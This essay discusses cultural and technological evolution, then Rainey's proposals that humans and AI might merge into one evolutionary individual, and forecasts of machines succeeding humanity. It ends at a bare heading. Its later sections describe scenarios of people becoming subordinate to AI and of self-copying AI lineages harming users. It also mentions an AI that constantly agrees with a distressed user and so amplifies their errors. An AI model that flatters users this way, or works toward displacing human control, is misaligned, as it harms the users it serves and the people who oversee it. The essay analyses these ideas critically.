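The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin wrote a standard statement of the three conditions for natural selection, but he doubted that they explain much about culture. In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia objected to models that treat a culture as a collection of traits that individuals acquire and pass on one at a time. Such models leave out the institutions that determine what people can learn and the power that some people have over others.

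In November 1928, for example, the Turkish parliament replaced the Arabic script with a Latin one, and from January 1929 publishers had to print new books in it. The Latin script spread because a government chose it and had the schools and the law to enforce that choice, not because individual learners compared the two scripts and gradually came to prefer one.

*Culture does evolve*, a reply to Fracchia and Lewontin, defends the Darwinian approach by arguing that it can combine general explanations with the details of particular histories. A Darwinian could add laws and schools to the model as part of the environment in which scripts compete. This would make the model more accurate, but most of the explanation would then come from the law, which itself has to be explained by politics.

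### Darwinian by degree

Godfrey-Smith offers a way out of the argument over whether culture is Darwinian, which is to treat it as a matter of degree. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of his 2009 book, sets out three of the scales he uses:

- how faithfully offspring resemble their parents;
- how far an individual's success depends on its own features, as opposed to its circumstances;
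- how smoothly success varies, so that a small change in a trait makes only a small difference.

Clear cases of natural selection score high on all three scales. A pop song that spreads because a record company promotes it scores low on the second, since a different song with the same promotion might have done as well. When people cleverly combine many sources, the score on the first is lower, because the result may not closely resemble any of them. In his summary of the 2014 workshop, Godfrey-Smith uses another three scales for culture. Culture is more Darwinian when people understand little of what they copy, when no central authority directs them, and when change comes in small steps.

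The pronunciation of a village dialect does well on the workshop scales, while the switch to the Latin alphabet does badly on all of them, because officials planned it, the state imposed it, and it happened in one jump. Nobody has turned these scales into measurements, so they can't settle close cases, but they make the continuity premise easier to assess. The premise is most plausible for dialects and for crafts that nobody fully understands. The industrial technologies that Agüera y Arcas places in the same series as cells and bodies are closer to the alphabet switch, because they come largely from engineers who plan ahead, often in firms that can change a product for millions of users at once.

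Nettle would reserve "Darwinian" for processes with clear lines of descent in which selection produces much of the design, and he thinks the useful question is what anyone gains by applying the term more widely. Applying it more widely helps the incorporation argument as little as widening the definition of a major transition does.

### How old cultural forms last or disappear

Culture can keep old forms in some ways that biology can't. Writing, for example, can preserve a form that nobody uses. Hebrew stopped being an everyday spoken language about 1,800 years ago, but Jews kept reading and writing it, and around the start of the twentieth century people began raising children in it again. Seeds and microbes can also survive bad conditions by staying dormant, but an extinct species has never come back after such a gap. But a record is useful only to someone who understands it. Archaeologists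 have hundreds of inscriptions in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, that nobody can read.

Joining branches also does less harm in culture than in biology, because people can combine ideas without using them up. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion stopped living on its own. But when a composer puts a folk tune into a symphony, villagers can go on singing it, so the tune is incorporated into the symphony and also coexists with it. Unless someone finds a way to copy people, though, a person who becomes part of a larger whole can't also remain outside it.

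People can learn from anyone, not only their parents, and this can help a cultural form survive or cause it to disappear. A song can outlast its composer's family if strangers like it. A language can vanish within a few generations even if its speakers have many grandchildren, because the grandchildren may learn another language at school. Whether a culture survives is therefore poor evidence of whether the people who created it do, and vice versa.

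When people rebuild a tradition as they learn it, its stability depends on how their minds work. Human colour vision, for example, keeps the meaning of "red" stable. Learners with different eyes might adopt the word and gradually move it to another part of the spectrum. Some human traditions may therefore last only as long as there are humans, or beings who think and perceive much as we do. Our culture might not survive intact without us, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to keep us.

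Foresight and power are the greatest threats to old forms. A designer can change an entrenched part together with whatever depends on it. The Turkish government did something close to this when it replaced the alphabet and changed the schoolbooks, newspapers and street signs to match. It helped that roughly nine in ten Turks could not read, so fewer people depended on the old script than in a literate country. The old books still exist, but most Turks today can't read them without special training.

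Foresight can also protect things. Farmers keep rare breeds of sheep that make them no money, and linguists record languages with only a handful of speakers left. Natural selection never preserves anything for being old or interesting. A later civilisation might decide to preserve humanity for similar reasons, but the forecast would then depend on that civilisation's values, which we cannot infer from the history of bacteria.

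## Technology and the survival of older inventions

Agüera y Arcas thinks inventions and organisms become more complex in the same way, by combining existing parts. In the conversation he published with Bratton, he credits the economist W. Brian Arthur with describing this process in technology. Each combination adds to the parts available, so new combinations come faster.

The dates support his example of the stone-tipped spear, which could not be made until there were stone points. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) dates our ancestors' first simple stone tools to about 2.6 million years ago and their first stone blades fixed to handles to perhaps 300,000 years ago. Smiths later made spear points of bronze and then iron, so the spear kept its point and shaft but no longer used stone. An invention may therefore need an earlier one at first and later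 do without it.

### Building with logic circuits

Arthur holds that people always build new technologies from existing ones. Arthur and Polak's *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004) gives the example of radio. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a vacuum tube in which a weak signal controls a stronger current, with other existing parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates pure waves, and both became parts of radio transmitters and receivers. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) supports this view, finding that the novelty in American patents comes mainly from combining technologies, although gradual refinement also matters a great deal.

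Arthur and Polak simulated the process with logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. They usually started with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both its inputs are 1. They also gave the computer a fixed list of needs, such as adding two numbers. It then repeated these steps:

1. Pick up to 12 existing components at random and wire them together.
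2. Compare the new circuit's outputs with those that each need requires.
3. If the circuit comes closer to meeting a need than any existing one, or does the same job more cheaply, keep it as a component for later circuits.
4. Put it in place of the circuit it has beaten, including inside every larger circuit that uses the old one.

Within 250,000 steps, the computer had built circuits that add two 4-bit numbers. With a shorter list of needs, it built an 8-bit adder in under 64,000 steps. A circuit with an 8-bit adder's 16 inputs and 9 outputs could compute any of more than 10^177,554 functions. Only one of these is correct addition, so blind search would have been hopeless. The computer succeeded by meeting simpler needs first. When Arthur and Polak removed one of these needs, the full adder (which adds two digits and a carry), the computer failed to build even a 2-bit adder in a million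 steps.

Not all the simpler circuits lasted, and the number in use sometimes fell. In one run, a circuit for logical implication appeared before the simpler circuit for negation and was used in many others, but its use declined as parts that needed fewer components appeared. A clumsier version of the implication circuit, with three useless inputs, fell out of use entirely. Removing one circuit could also leave its components unused, and then the components of those components. Arthur and Polak call these chains of losses avalanches. Most were small and a few were large.

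The simulation supports the premise that new technologies combine older ones, but not the conclusion that the older ones therefore persist. It can't be used to estimate how often real inventions disappear, because Arthur and Polak chose the rule for when one circuit replaces another. Their rules also prevent the NAND gate from being replaced, since every circuit contains NAND gates and a new circuit can't replace one of its own components.

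### Valves and transistors

Transistors largely replaced valves as the basic parts of electronics. Early electronic computers used valves as switches, and radios used them to amplify signals. Valves were bulky and hot, and they burned out. In 1947 researchers at Bell Labs built the first transistor, which could do the same jobs in far less space and with far less power. By the end of the 1960s, nearly all new radios and computers used transistors.

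When transistors replaced valves, engineers had to adjust the circuits for lower voltages, but a radio still had amplifiers, an oscillator and a mixer, connected in much the same order. The design outlasted the valves that had made it possible. Logic circuits depend even less on particular parts. A NAND gate can be made from valves, transistors or mechanical relays, and the rest of the computer will work as long as the gate's outputs are correct and arrive in time.

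A few factories still make valves, mostly for guitar amplifiers and expensive hi-fi, and nearly every microwave oven contains a special kind of valve. Whether this counts as survival depends on the definition.

### Kelly and Krulwich

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, claims that no "species of technology" has ever gone extinct worldwide, meaning that somebody somewhere still makes new examples of every tool. The science journalist Robert Krulwich told him it would take half an hour to find an exception. In KUNC's *Tools never die waddaya mean never* (2011), Krulwich reports that he failed to find one. He found that carbon paper, parts for steam cars and Paleolithic hammers were all still being made, as was every farm tool on six pages of an 1895 mail-order catalogue.

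The catalogue is Kelly's best evidence because it lets him start with a list from an earlier date and trace every item on it forward. But the comparison covers little more than a century and includes only tools that sold well enough to be in a national catalogue. A search like Krulwich's can't find inventions that died out before anyone recorded them.

Krulwich then asked the public for suggestions and chose three. In *Technologies Don’t Go Extinct*, Kelly describes answering each of them:

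| Krulwich's candidate | Kelly's answer |
|---|---|
| The *corvus*, a spiked bridge that Roman crews dropped onto enemy ships | People still make gangplanks for boats |
| Ferrite memory cores, which stored data in early computers | Manufacturers still make ferrite cores for other uses |
| Radium suppositories | Doctors still use radioactive devices in the rectum |

Krulwich may have conceded too soon, because a gangplank doesn't hold an enemy ship in place, and a ferrite core that reduces interference in a cable doesn't store data. Kelly admits the dispute may be semantic. Collins (2012), in *The evolution of cornets*, wonders whether "species" is the right word for a technology. If the species is "hammer", it will probably never die out, but if it is one model of mobile phone, it may last only a few years. The same problem arose in comparing all bacteria with *Homo sapiens*.

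Even if Kelly is right that someone still makes almost every older invention, most may no longer be used for the jobs that once made them common. People now make stone hammers mainly out of interest. Kelly's better examples are technologies still used for their original purpose, such as oxcarts in Burma and hand spinning in Bolivia. In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he adds that more bicycles than cars are sold each year. He also describes technology as layered, with the digital economy resting on industry and industry resting on farming, which now takes up about a third of the world's land. This is a fair example of newer technology incorporating older technology. But a layer can last while its contents change, and in rich countries machines now do most of the sowing and harvesting that people once did by hand.

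### Tasmania

Kelly concedes that societies have occasionally lost a working technology. Nobody knows the exact recipe for Greek fire, the burning liquid that the Byzantines shot at enemy ships. People in Tasmania may have lost much more technology.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and bark canoes. Archaeologists have found bone tools at least 18,000 years old in Tasmania. At Rocky Cape, they found one bone tool for every 3 stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians had also lost or never developed the technique of fixing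 points to handles, so the men hunted with one-piece spears.

Henrich's explanation is the number of people who could learn from one another. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but occasionally someone does better, and this is more likely in a large group. The average skill changes in each generation by

*β* (ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*

Here *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill, and *β* measures how much the results vary. Suppose *β* is 1. For a difficult skill with an *α* of 7, a group of 1,000 improves by about 0.5 per generation, while a group of 200 gets worse by about 1.1. For an easy skill with an *α* of 3, both groups improve. A small, isolated population could therefore lose complicated tools while improving simple ones. This fits Tasmania, where some stone tools got slightly better.

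Critics have questioned whether Tasmanians lost some technologies and whether population size explains the losses. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and most Australian archaeologists conclude that people stopped fishing. Henrich acknowledges a rival suggestion that the bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. The anthropologist Dwight Read doubted that the simple toolkit was a sign of failure. Henrich's *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006) defended the model against this critique. The decline of bone tools is better established than its cause, and other researchers see little evidence that population size explains such changes, in Tasmania or elsewhere.

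This is consistent with Kelly's claim, because people on the mainland still made bone tools. An invention that dies out in one place can survive in another, but if humanity died out, there would be no other population of humans elsewhere.

### Cornets

Inventions can also come back. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge collects cornets, brass instruments similar to trumpets, and tried to work out their family tree as if they were fossils. *Cornets* (2013) describes his first tree, which covered 36 instruments and was based on 17 features. It looked more like a bush because new features appeared in many lines at once. In 2007 he and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead, made by combining three computer analyses. According to *Cornets*, other people probably could not repeat the way they combined them, so the exact links are uncertain.

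There is good evidence that cornet makers borrowed designs from one another. Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's bell, its flared end, from the right of the valves to the left, which made the instrument easier to grip. Other makers copied the change and added it to cheaper models with an older type of valve. Courtois's design, which also had a deep bend like a shepherd's crook, dominated the market for decades and then almost vanished around 1900, apparently because buyers wanted something that looked modern. Makers now produce it again.

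Instrument makers could revive the design because old instruments, catalogues and drawings had survived, and because players wanted it. Nobody can revive trilobites this way. But nothing had protected the design from disappearing when tastes changed, even though it played as well as ever.

### Old software

An old invention is more likely to survive when people depend on it than when they merely like it. The US Internal Revenue Service set up its computer file of individual taxpayers' accounts in the 1960s and still relied on it some sixty years later. Many banks and governments still run programs in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. When unemployment claims surged in April 2020, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, because the state's benefit system depended on it and few programmers knew how to use it.

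Such programs become entrenched much as old genes do. Over the decades, programmers add rules for each change in the law, and other programs come to rely on the results, sometimes including the mistakes. A replacement must reproduce behaviour that nobody has fully written down. IBM has replaced its mainframe computers many times since 1964, but it designs the new ones to run the old programs.

Still, an organisation can end this dependence if it is willing to pay. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its central banking system between 2008 and 2013, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. It moved accounts to the new system in stages to avoid the risk of a single switch. Customers kept their accounts and balances, which were now managed by different software.

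Entrenched software stays in use as long as replacing it seems more expensive or risky than keeping it. That can be a long time, but anything that makes replacement cheaper will shorten it.

### Keeping the job and changing the part

The table sorts some of these cases by what happened to the older invention.

| Older invention | What does its main job now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Bicycles, alongside cars | Coexistence |
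| COBOL programs in banks | The same programs, inside newer systems | Incorporation |
| Ferrite memory core | Memory chips | Survival of parts, since the rings have other uses |
| Valve in radios and computers | Transistors | Replacement, with coexistence in a few niches |
| Bone tools in Tasmania | Other tools, or nothing | Local disappearance |

Outcomes for older technologies range from coexistence with newer ones to disappearance, so technology doesn't support a general rule that earlier forms persist. Replacement is also easy to overlook, because the new technology often takes over the same job without interruption. Radios were still radios after transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and a bank's customers may not notice when it replaces its software.

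Casals, Eldredge and colleagues find similarities between technological and biological evolution, including descent with variation, selection and tinkering, but also essential differences. One difference is that engineers can define a job separately from the thing that does it. For example, an electrical standard specifies the voltage and frequency of the supply but not how to generate it, so power companies can replace every generator without customers having to buy new lamps.

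Living things also sometimes replace a part while keeping its function, as when cicadas acquired a fungus that makes the nutrients their bacteria used to supply. But the cicadas had to survive and breed throughout the change. Engineers can build a substitute separately, test it for years and install it only when it works. The more exactly they can specify what a part does, the less reason they have to keep that particular part.

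Machines have already replaced people in some roles. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person employed to do calculations, often in a large team at an observatory or an aircraft laboratory. Electronic machines took over the work and the job title. The people found other work or retired, and their survival had never depended on being needed for arithmetic.

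## Humans and AI as parts of one evolutionary individual

The people who once worked as computers lost that work to machines, but this did not affect their ability to have children. Some biologists have asked what would happen if people and AI came to reproduce together. A person and an AI would then form a composite that might vary, reproduce and face natural selection as one unit. This is the most literal version of the incorporation argument, because humans would go through the same kind of transition that produced the complex cell.

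Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, Germany, has developed the idea in three articles since 2023. He also worked on the experiment that turned bacterial cheats into the germ line of a mat.

### A transition imposed by law

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) starts with the example of a pond where reeds make it possible for mats of microbes to produce new mats. Rainey calls an environment that makes this possible a scaffold, and argues that people could build one out of laws or customs.

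An experiment from his laboratory shows how a scaffold can hold two partners together. The researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of a bacterium that differed only in colour, one glowing red and the other green, so that every well looked yellow. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they picked wells at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over completely after 35 rounds. Both strains survived when the researchers picked the yellowest wells instead.

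Neither strain helped the other, so only the researchers' rule kept them together. Rainey expects that longer selection would favour mutants that interact with their partner, until the pair stayed together without the rule. This has happened in mathematical models, but the experiment shows only that a rule can hold a pair together while someone enforces it.

In the human version, a law would require everyone to have an AI device that learns from its owner, and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. People already vary and reproduce, and the copying would let the devices reproduce too. Each child would grow up with an AI that its parents had shaped. If some person-AI pairs raised more children than others because of how the person and the AI worked together, natural selection could act on the pairs. Rainey notes that a weak form of this already happens when parents hand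 down old phones with their apps still installed.

He thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria, because two inherited sets could conflict. He also thinks AI fits this role better than a hammer, which people also depend on and design to suit their needs. AI can learn from its owner and respond at once, he argues, so dependence on it could deepen much faster.

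Rainey called this kind of transition "imminently realizable", although he thought people were very unlikely to evolve into anything like a beehive. Carmel and colleagues, who introduced the journal issue containing his article, described attempts to picture the new organism as more speculative than the issue's other work. Rainey's main worry was that a state or a religious group would tamper with what the devices pass on. This is a serious problem because the scheme needs an authority that can decide what every family's devices must do.

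### AI as the nucleus

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg took a different approach in a 2025 opinion article in *PNAS*. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the article's opening, which describes an AI that is spread throughout the world's societies and doesn't replicate. Nobody would need to plan this, because competition between firms or countries might favour AI that fits ever more closely into people's lives.

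Rainey and Hochberg compare this with the origin of the complex cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises their view that humans would supply reproduction and energy, while AI would handle information. It also lists what they regard as early signs. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can have. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. Those who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it hard to manage without it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes Rainey and Hochberg as writing that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual".

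They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because both microbes reproduced independently before they merged, whereas people built AI. A more basic difficulty is that a single worldwide system would have no rivals and no offspring, so natural selection could not act on it. Bownds takes the proposal to mean that cultures with different AI systems would compete. Those cultures would be rivals, but cultures and states rarely leave offspring.

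### Three routes

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey calls a transition autogenic if a lineage produces a new component itself and then makes it part of its own system of inheritance. The cheats in the bacterial mats are a precedent, since they arose inside the mat and became its means of reproduction. The tumours that spread between dogs also arose inside an animal, but they became parasites. Something that people have made could in principle become either part of their system of inheritance or a parasite.

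Rainey distinguishes three routes by which humans and AI might become an evolutionary individual:

| | Lasting AI that doesn't reproduce | AI lineages that reproduce | AI that children inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | People; the AI changes but has no siblings | People and AIs, separately | Pairs of a person and an AI |
| What reproduces | People only | People and AIs, at first independently | Pairs, whenever people have children |
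| What offspring inherit | Human genes and culture | Each partner's own traits, and joint traits only if the partners' offspring stay together | Human genes and the contents of the parents' AI |
| Is the composite an evolutionary individual? | No, or only barely | Possibly | Yes, if transmission is reliable and some pairs do better than others |

Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit the description of lasting AI. Their developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so they change in a roughly Lamarckian way. Such AI could affect human evolution by changing which people have the most children, as farming did. It could come close to a transition if institutions allowed people to have children only while using a particular AI system, but even then only people would reproduce. By this standard, the worldwide system that Rainey and Hochberg described a year earlier would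 not be an evolutionary individual, although it might help to produce one.

AI lineages would copy themselves with variations, and the versions that copied best would become more common. People could then form partnerships with them, as aphids did with the bacterium *Buchnera*. Rainey expects conflicts of interest, which the partners would have to control by punishing cheats or choosing whom to work with. Such conflicts are plausible because an AI that can copy itself to new users might do well even if it harmed some of them, like a microbe that can change hosts.

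*Cognition spaces* (2026), which Hochberg co-wrote, similarly warns that people could become harmfully dependent on AI or lose their autonomy unless something aligns the incentives of humans and AI and suppresses conflict between them.

The inherited AI is essentially Rainey's 2023 scheme, and he considers it the clearest candidate. It requires no changes to human genes, only a stable rule that children receive an AI derived from their parents' AI, so that human-AI pairs have offspring pairs. Rainey has since become more cautious. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the new article "does not predict that this will happen" but sets out how to recognise such a transition.

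### Firms that copy themselves

Rainey also gives an example involving firms, which vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. Suppose a delivery company's AI contained the company's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and way of making decisions. The owners could install a copy in another city and hire new people, whom the AI would train to work as the original staff do. The new firm would resemble its parent, and firms whose copies prospered would make more copies. Rainey expects such firms would hire, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

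Schönfeldt develops the idea further in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Most organisations don't replicate today because training people and transferring a way of working is expensive. AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, may soon make this cheap. Schönfeldt's preliminary conclusion is that competition between replicating firms could bind people and AI into a new evolutionary individual, even if nobody intended it.

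This is the most plausible of the proposals about reproduction, because a firm could have offspring within weeks and without a new law. Fast-food chains already copy restaurants with manuals and training courses, though this has not made the cooks parts of an organism. An AI could copy much more of a firm than a manual can, so the offspring would be more like the parent.

But the resemblance would be in the software. The people would come from outside each time, as a hermit crab's shells come from other animals. A driver's children don't inherit the job, and a driver who leaves can work for someone else. Schönfeldt argues that belonging to such a firm would increase its members' evolutionary fitness, but a firm's success is measured in money and copies, and an employee of a profitable firm doesn't necessarily have more children. The firm and its AI could therefore become an evolutionary individual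 that uses people but doesn't include them as parts.

It might not use many, either. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece, predicts that AI will enter the world through hybrids, such as a company with a human owner in which machines do the research and run the operations. It adds that such hybrids may be dangerous even if AI has no desire to dominate, because the humans in them could provide that desire.

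### Fifty models in a generation

The families in Rainey's scheme would evolve much more slowly than firms. Suppose that children inherit their AI from one parent, that half of all families start with one kind of assistant, and that those families raise 2.2 children on average while the others raise 2.0. That is a large difference by the standards of natural selection, but after ten generations, or 250 years at 25 years per generation, that kind of assistant would have spread only from 50 to 72 percent of families.

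AI companies release new models every few months. If a family's assistant changed models every six months, it would go through 50 models in a 25-year generation and 500 in ten generations. Selection could act on human-AI pairs only if something distinctive about a family's AI survived all these changes. If each new model preserved 95 percent of it, only 8 percent would be left after one generation (0.95 to the power 50). Keeping half would require each change to preserve about 98.6 percent.

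A difference in speed doesn't by itself rule out humans and AI forming one evolutionary individual, since mitochondria also divide many times during one human life. But a cell copies mitochondrial DNA almost exactly, while an AI company may replace a model with one of a different design. The company also gives the same new model to millions of families at once, which removes differences between the families.

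Rainey could answer that a family's records, preferences and past conversations might pass intact from each model to the next, so children would inherit something lasting that might well affect their lives. But they would be inheriting the family's archive, and the AI that read it would still be replaceable.

The scheme would also have to meet the conditions that make mergers last in biology. A law could impose joint inheritance. Dependence might follow, but people would probably depend on AI in general, not on a particular assistant.

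The main obstacle is that a family could replace its AI assistant with a better one. Even cicadas have replaced ancient symbionts, and switching assistants should be much easier. A family might hesitate if no rival's AI could read its thirty years of records, but the assistant's maker could still close the service or go bankrupt. A law could forbid switching, but it would probably not last for the many generations that natural selection would take, because families would see people in other countries using something better.

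### Dependence without joint reproduction

The early signs that Rainey and Hochberg describe are mostly of influence and dependence. On the strict definition, these count as a transition only if the partners also reproduce together. People in every known society cook, and most of us would struggle to live on raw wild food, but a person and a cooking fire are not an evolutionary individual. Rainey makes the same point about tools and language, which have changed human evolution without becoming parts of a new individual.

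A society could therefore depend so heavily on AI that it would collapse within a week of losing it, and still contain no new evolutionary individual. That dependence would matter enormously to the people in the society, but they couldn't expect natural selection to have adapted the AI to keep them alive, as it has adapted bodies to keep their cells alive.

Dependence can also deepen without helping anybody. *Cognition spaces* describes how errors and delusions can grow when a lonely or distressed person becomes attached to an AI that constantly agrees with them. The two are closely connected, but the person no longer corrects the mistakes that arise between them.

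The same article raises the possibility that what reproduces is neither the person nor the AI but the phrases and ideas that pass between them. It proposes a simple model in which the exposure *E* of people or language models to an idea changes at the rate

d*E*/d*t* = *α* (*Nx* − *E*)

Here *x* is how common the idea is, *N* is how much text people and models are producing, and *α* is how quickly they forget. The model assumes that people forget faster than AI does. If *α* were 1 per year for people and 0.1 for language models, and everyone stopped mentioning an idea, people would lose half their exposure to it in about eight months and the models in about seven years. These numbers are illustrative, and the article doesn't yet test the model. If the model is roughly right, ideas could evolve in ways that help them spread more than they help people. Some human ideas might also last longer,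 but that would preserve only parts of humanity.

ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* asks what evidence would show that a new system of inheritance or a new kind of individual was emerging. For Rainey's scheme, researchers could check whether children's assistants behave more like their parents' assistants than like strangers', and whether the resemblance lasts through several changes of model. They would then have to show that differences between human-AI pairs affect how many children people raise, after controlling for wealth and education. Nobody seems to have attempted this yet.

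### Whether a composite would have one mind

People attracted to the idea of merging with AI usually imagine a shared or enlarged mind. Rainey's conditions concern reproduction and inheritance, and they could all be met without such a mind. An oak tree, for example, is an evolutionary individual, but most people doubt that it has a mind.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that for a composite to be a single thinker, the person and the AI would also have to maintain some of their knowledge jointly. Suppose you tell an AI about a childhood holiday and it updates its record. The record later changes how you remember the holiday, what you tell your children about it and where you decide to go next, and you can still correct the record when it is wrong. If this went on for years across many parts of your life, Shi would count it as evidence of a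 shared mind.

Shi describes five levels of integration:

1. **Tool use.** Taking the AI away leaves the person's habits of thought as they were.
2. **Scaffolding.** The AI finds and organises information, but the person sets the goals and judges the results.
3. **Recurrent coupling.** The two develop lasting routines in which each responds to the other.
4. **Partial integration.** They build up shared records, so what they do next depends on their history together.
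5. **Full integration.** They jointly maintain and revise an understanding of events, and use it in many different kinds of thinking.

Shi considers scaffolding common today and recurrent coupling an emerging practice. Partial integration may be possible with some AI agents, but nobody has shown full integration, which requires more than dependence. For example, a driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system remains an outside aid.

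Shi admits that this standard is a theoretical choice. Philosophers who put less weight on inner representations, and more on how a person acts with the things around them, might accept a shared mind sooner. But a group can clearly be a cognitive individual without being an evolutionary one, or the reverse. Two writers could share notes and memories for fifty years without having joint offspring. And even if Rainey's law worked perfectly, each person might still have a separate mind that ended at death, as it does now, while the family's AI passed to the next generation.

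### Which partner would be in charge

Rainey warns that if selection came to act on humans and AI together, people might not be in control. In each past transition he discusses, the parts lost much of their independence. In the complex cell, the archaeon's lineage gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion. Although people started the association with AI, selection on the composite would favour whatever arrangement left the most offspring. If AI were better at coordinating reproduction, development and the flow of information, people could end up in what Rainey calls an "essential but subordinate role".

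In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, Rao (2026) applies the same comparison to human culture, with people as the mitochondria and AI as the nucleus. Rao thinks this prospect is not obviously good or bad.

The general point is sound, because natural selection does not favor a lineage for having started a partnership. It is harder to predict which partner would end up subordinate. With mitochondria, chloroplasts and *Buchnera*, the subordinate partner was the one that lived inside the other. An AI that a family carries around and passes to its children resembles a symbiont, with people as its host. But if people found work, romantic partners and schools through one large AI system, they would look more like the symbionts. The danger of people becoming subordinate therefore seems greater with the large shared systems that Rainey thinks are furthest from forming a true evolutionary individual.

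"Essential" may also be optimistic, since many cicadas have replaced their once essential *Hodgkinia* with a fungus.

### A society of people and machines

Evans and colleagues published their forecast of a plural, social AI entangled with people in *Science* in 2026. It starts from the same list of transitions as Rainey's warning but is much more optimistic. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of thinking together. Primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger groups, language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy allowed institutions to do what no single member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to know how the whole economy worked.

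They also cite their own research on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that work through a problem before answering. The models' reasoning often reads like an argument between several people who question and check one another. When the researchers encouraged this kind of reasoning, the models became more accurate. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made such debates more common.

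This is good evidence that debate helps AI to reason. But a model can debate with itself, or with copies of itself, without any people, so the claim that AI will remain entangled with humans needs separate support. Evans and colleagues point out that language models learned from what people wrote and that people now work with AI in mixed teams, or "centaurs". Neither fact shows that the entanglement will last, because the first is about AI's origins and the second could change.

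Centaurs also differ greatly from the composites Rainey describes. Evans and colleagues expect each person to join and leave several such teams every day. The cells of a body can't leave, and that is largely why selection came to act on the body as a whole. A society of centaurs might suit people much better than being absorbed into a larger organism, as mitochondria were, but because people could still leave their teams, past transitions are a poor guide to how it will turn out.

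The idea is gaining support from institutions. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, suggest that general AI may arrive as societies of agents instead of a single mind. On 17 and 18 September 2026, a working group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, discussed whether symbiogenesis is a useful way to think about humans and AI. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, participants included biologists, philosophers, social scientists and a historian of science fiction. The group plans to write a position paper and is seeking money for research on centaurs. Evans called the approach promising, but the group has not yet published results.

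Google paid for part of the meeting. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who organised it with Alice Guan of Google, all listed a Google research team among their affiliations on their joint article. Google sells AI and has an interest in people seeing it as a partner that becomes part of them. This doesn't make the organisers wrong, and Agüera y Arcas has explained his reasons at length. Rainey, who declared no such ties, uses much the same biology to warn that people could lose control.

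To address the problem of control, Evans and colleagues propose that AI agents should work within institutions like courts and markets, with some AI systems checking others and humans in the loop. They point out that the roles of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom are well defined whoever fills them, and that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to perform its role. This is a sensible way to organise a very large number of agents, but it would also make the people in those institutions easier to replace, since a role that any competent agent can fill doesn't have to go to a human.

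## Replacement of humans by successors

People have used evolution to predict the end of human supremacy almost since Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1863, the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine?* that many who made such predictions assumed that evolution progresses towards higher intelligence and that machines are the next step.

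The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a fuller forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to inherit our culture instead of our genes, to work for us for a while, and then to go their own way while humanity faded like an ageing parent. He took his precedent from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. Organic molecules at first helped the crystals to replicate and later replicated without them. Few researchers accept the clay hypothesis today, but if it were right, life would have begun with a complete replacement, in which the earlier form made the later one possible and no part of it survived in the later one. The replacement Moravec forecast would be somewhat less complete, since our knowledge would survive, and he thought some people might transfer their minds into machines.

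*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* recounts a meeting at which the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The article counters that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves without any human help, and keep getting better at it. Much of the recent debate is about how close AI is to doing that, and whether it must do so to succeed humans.

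### Competition between AI systems

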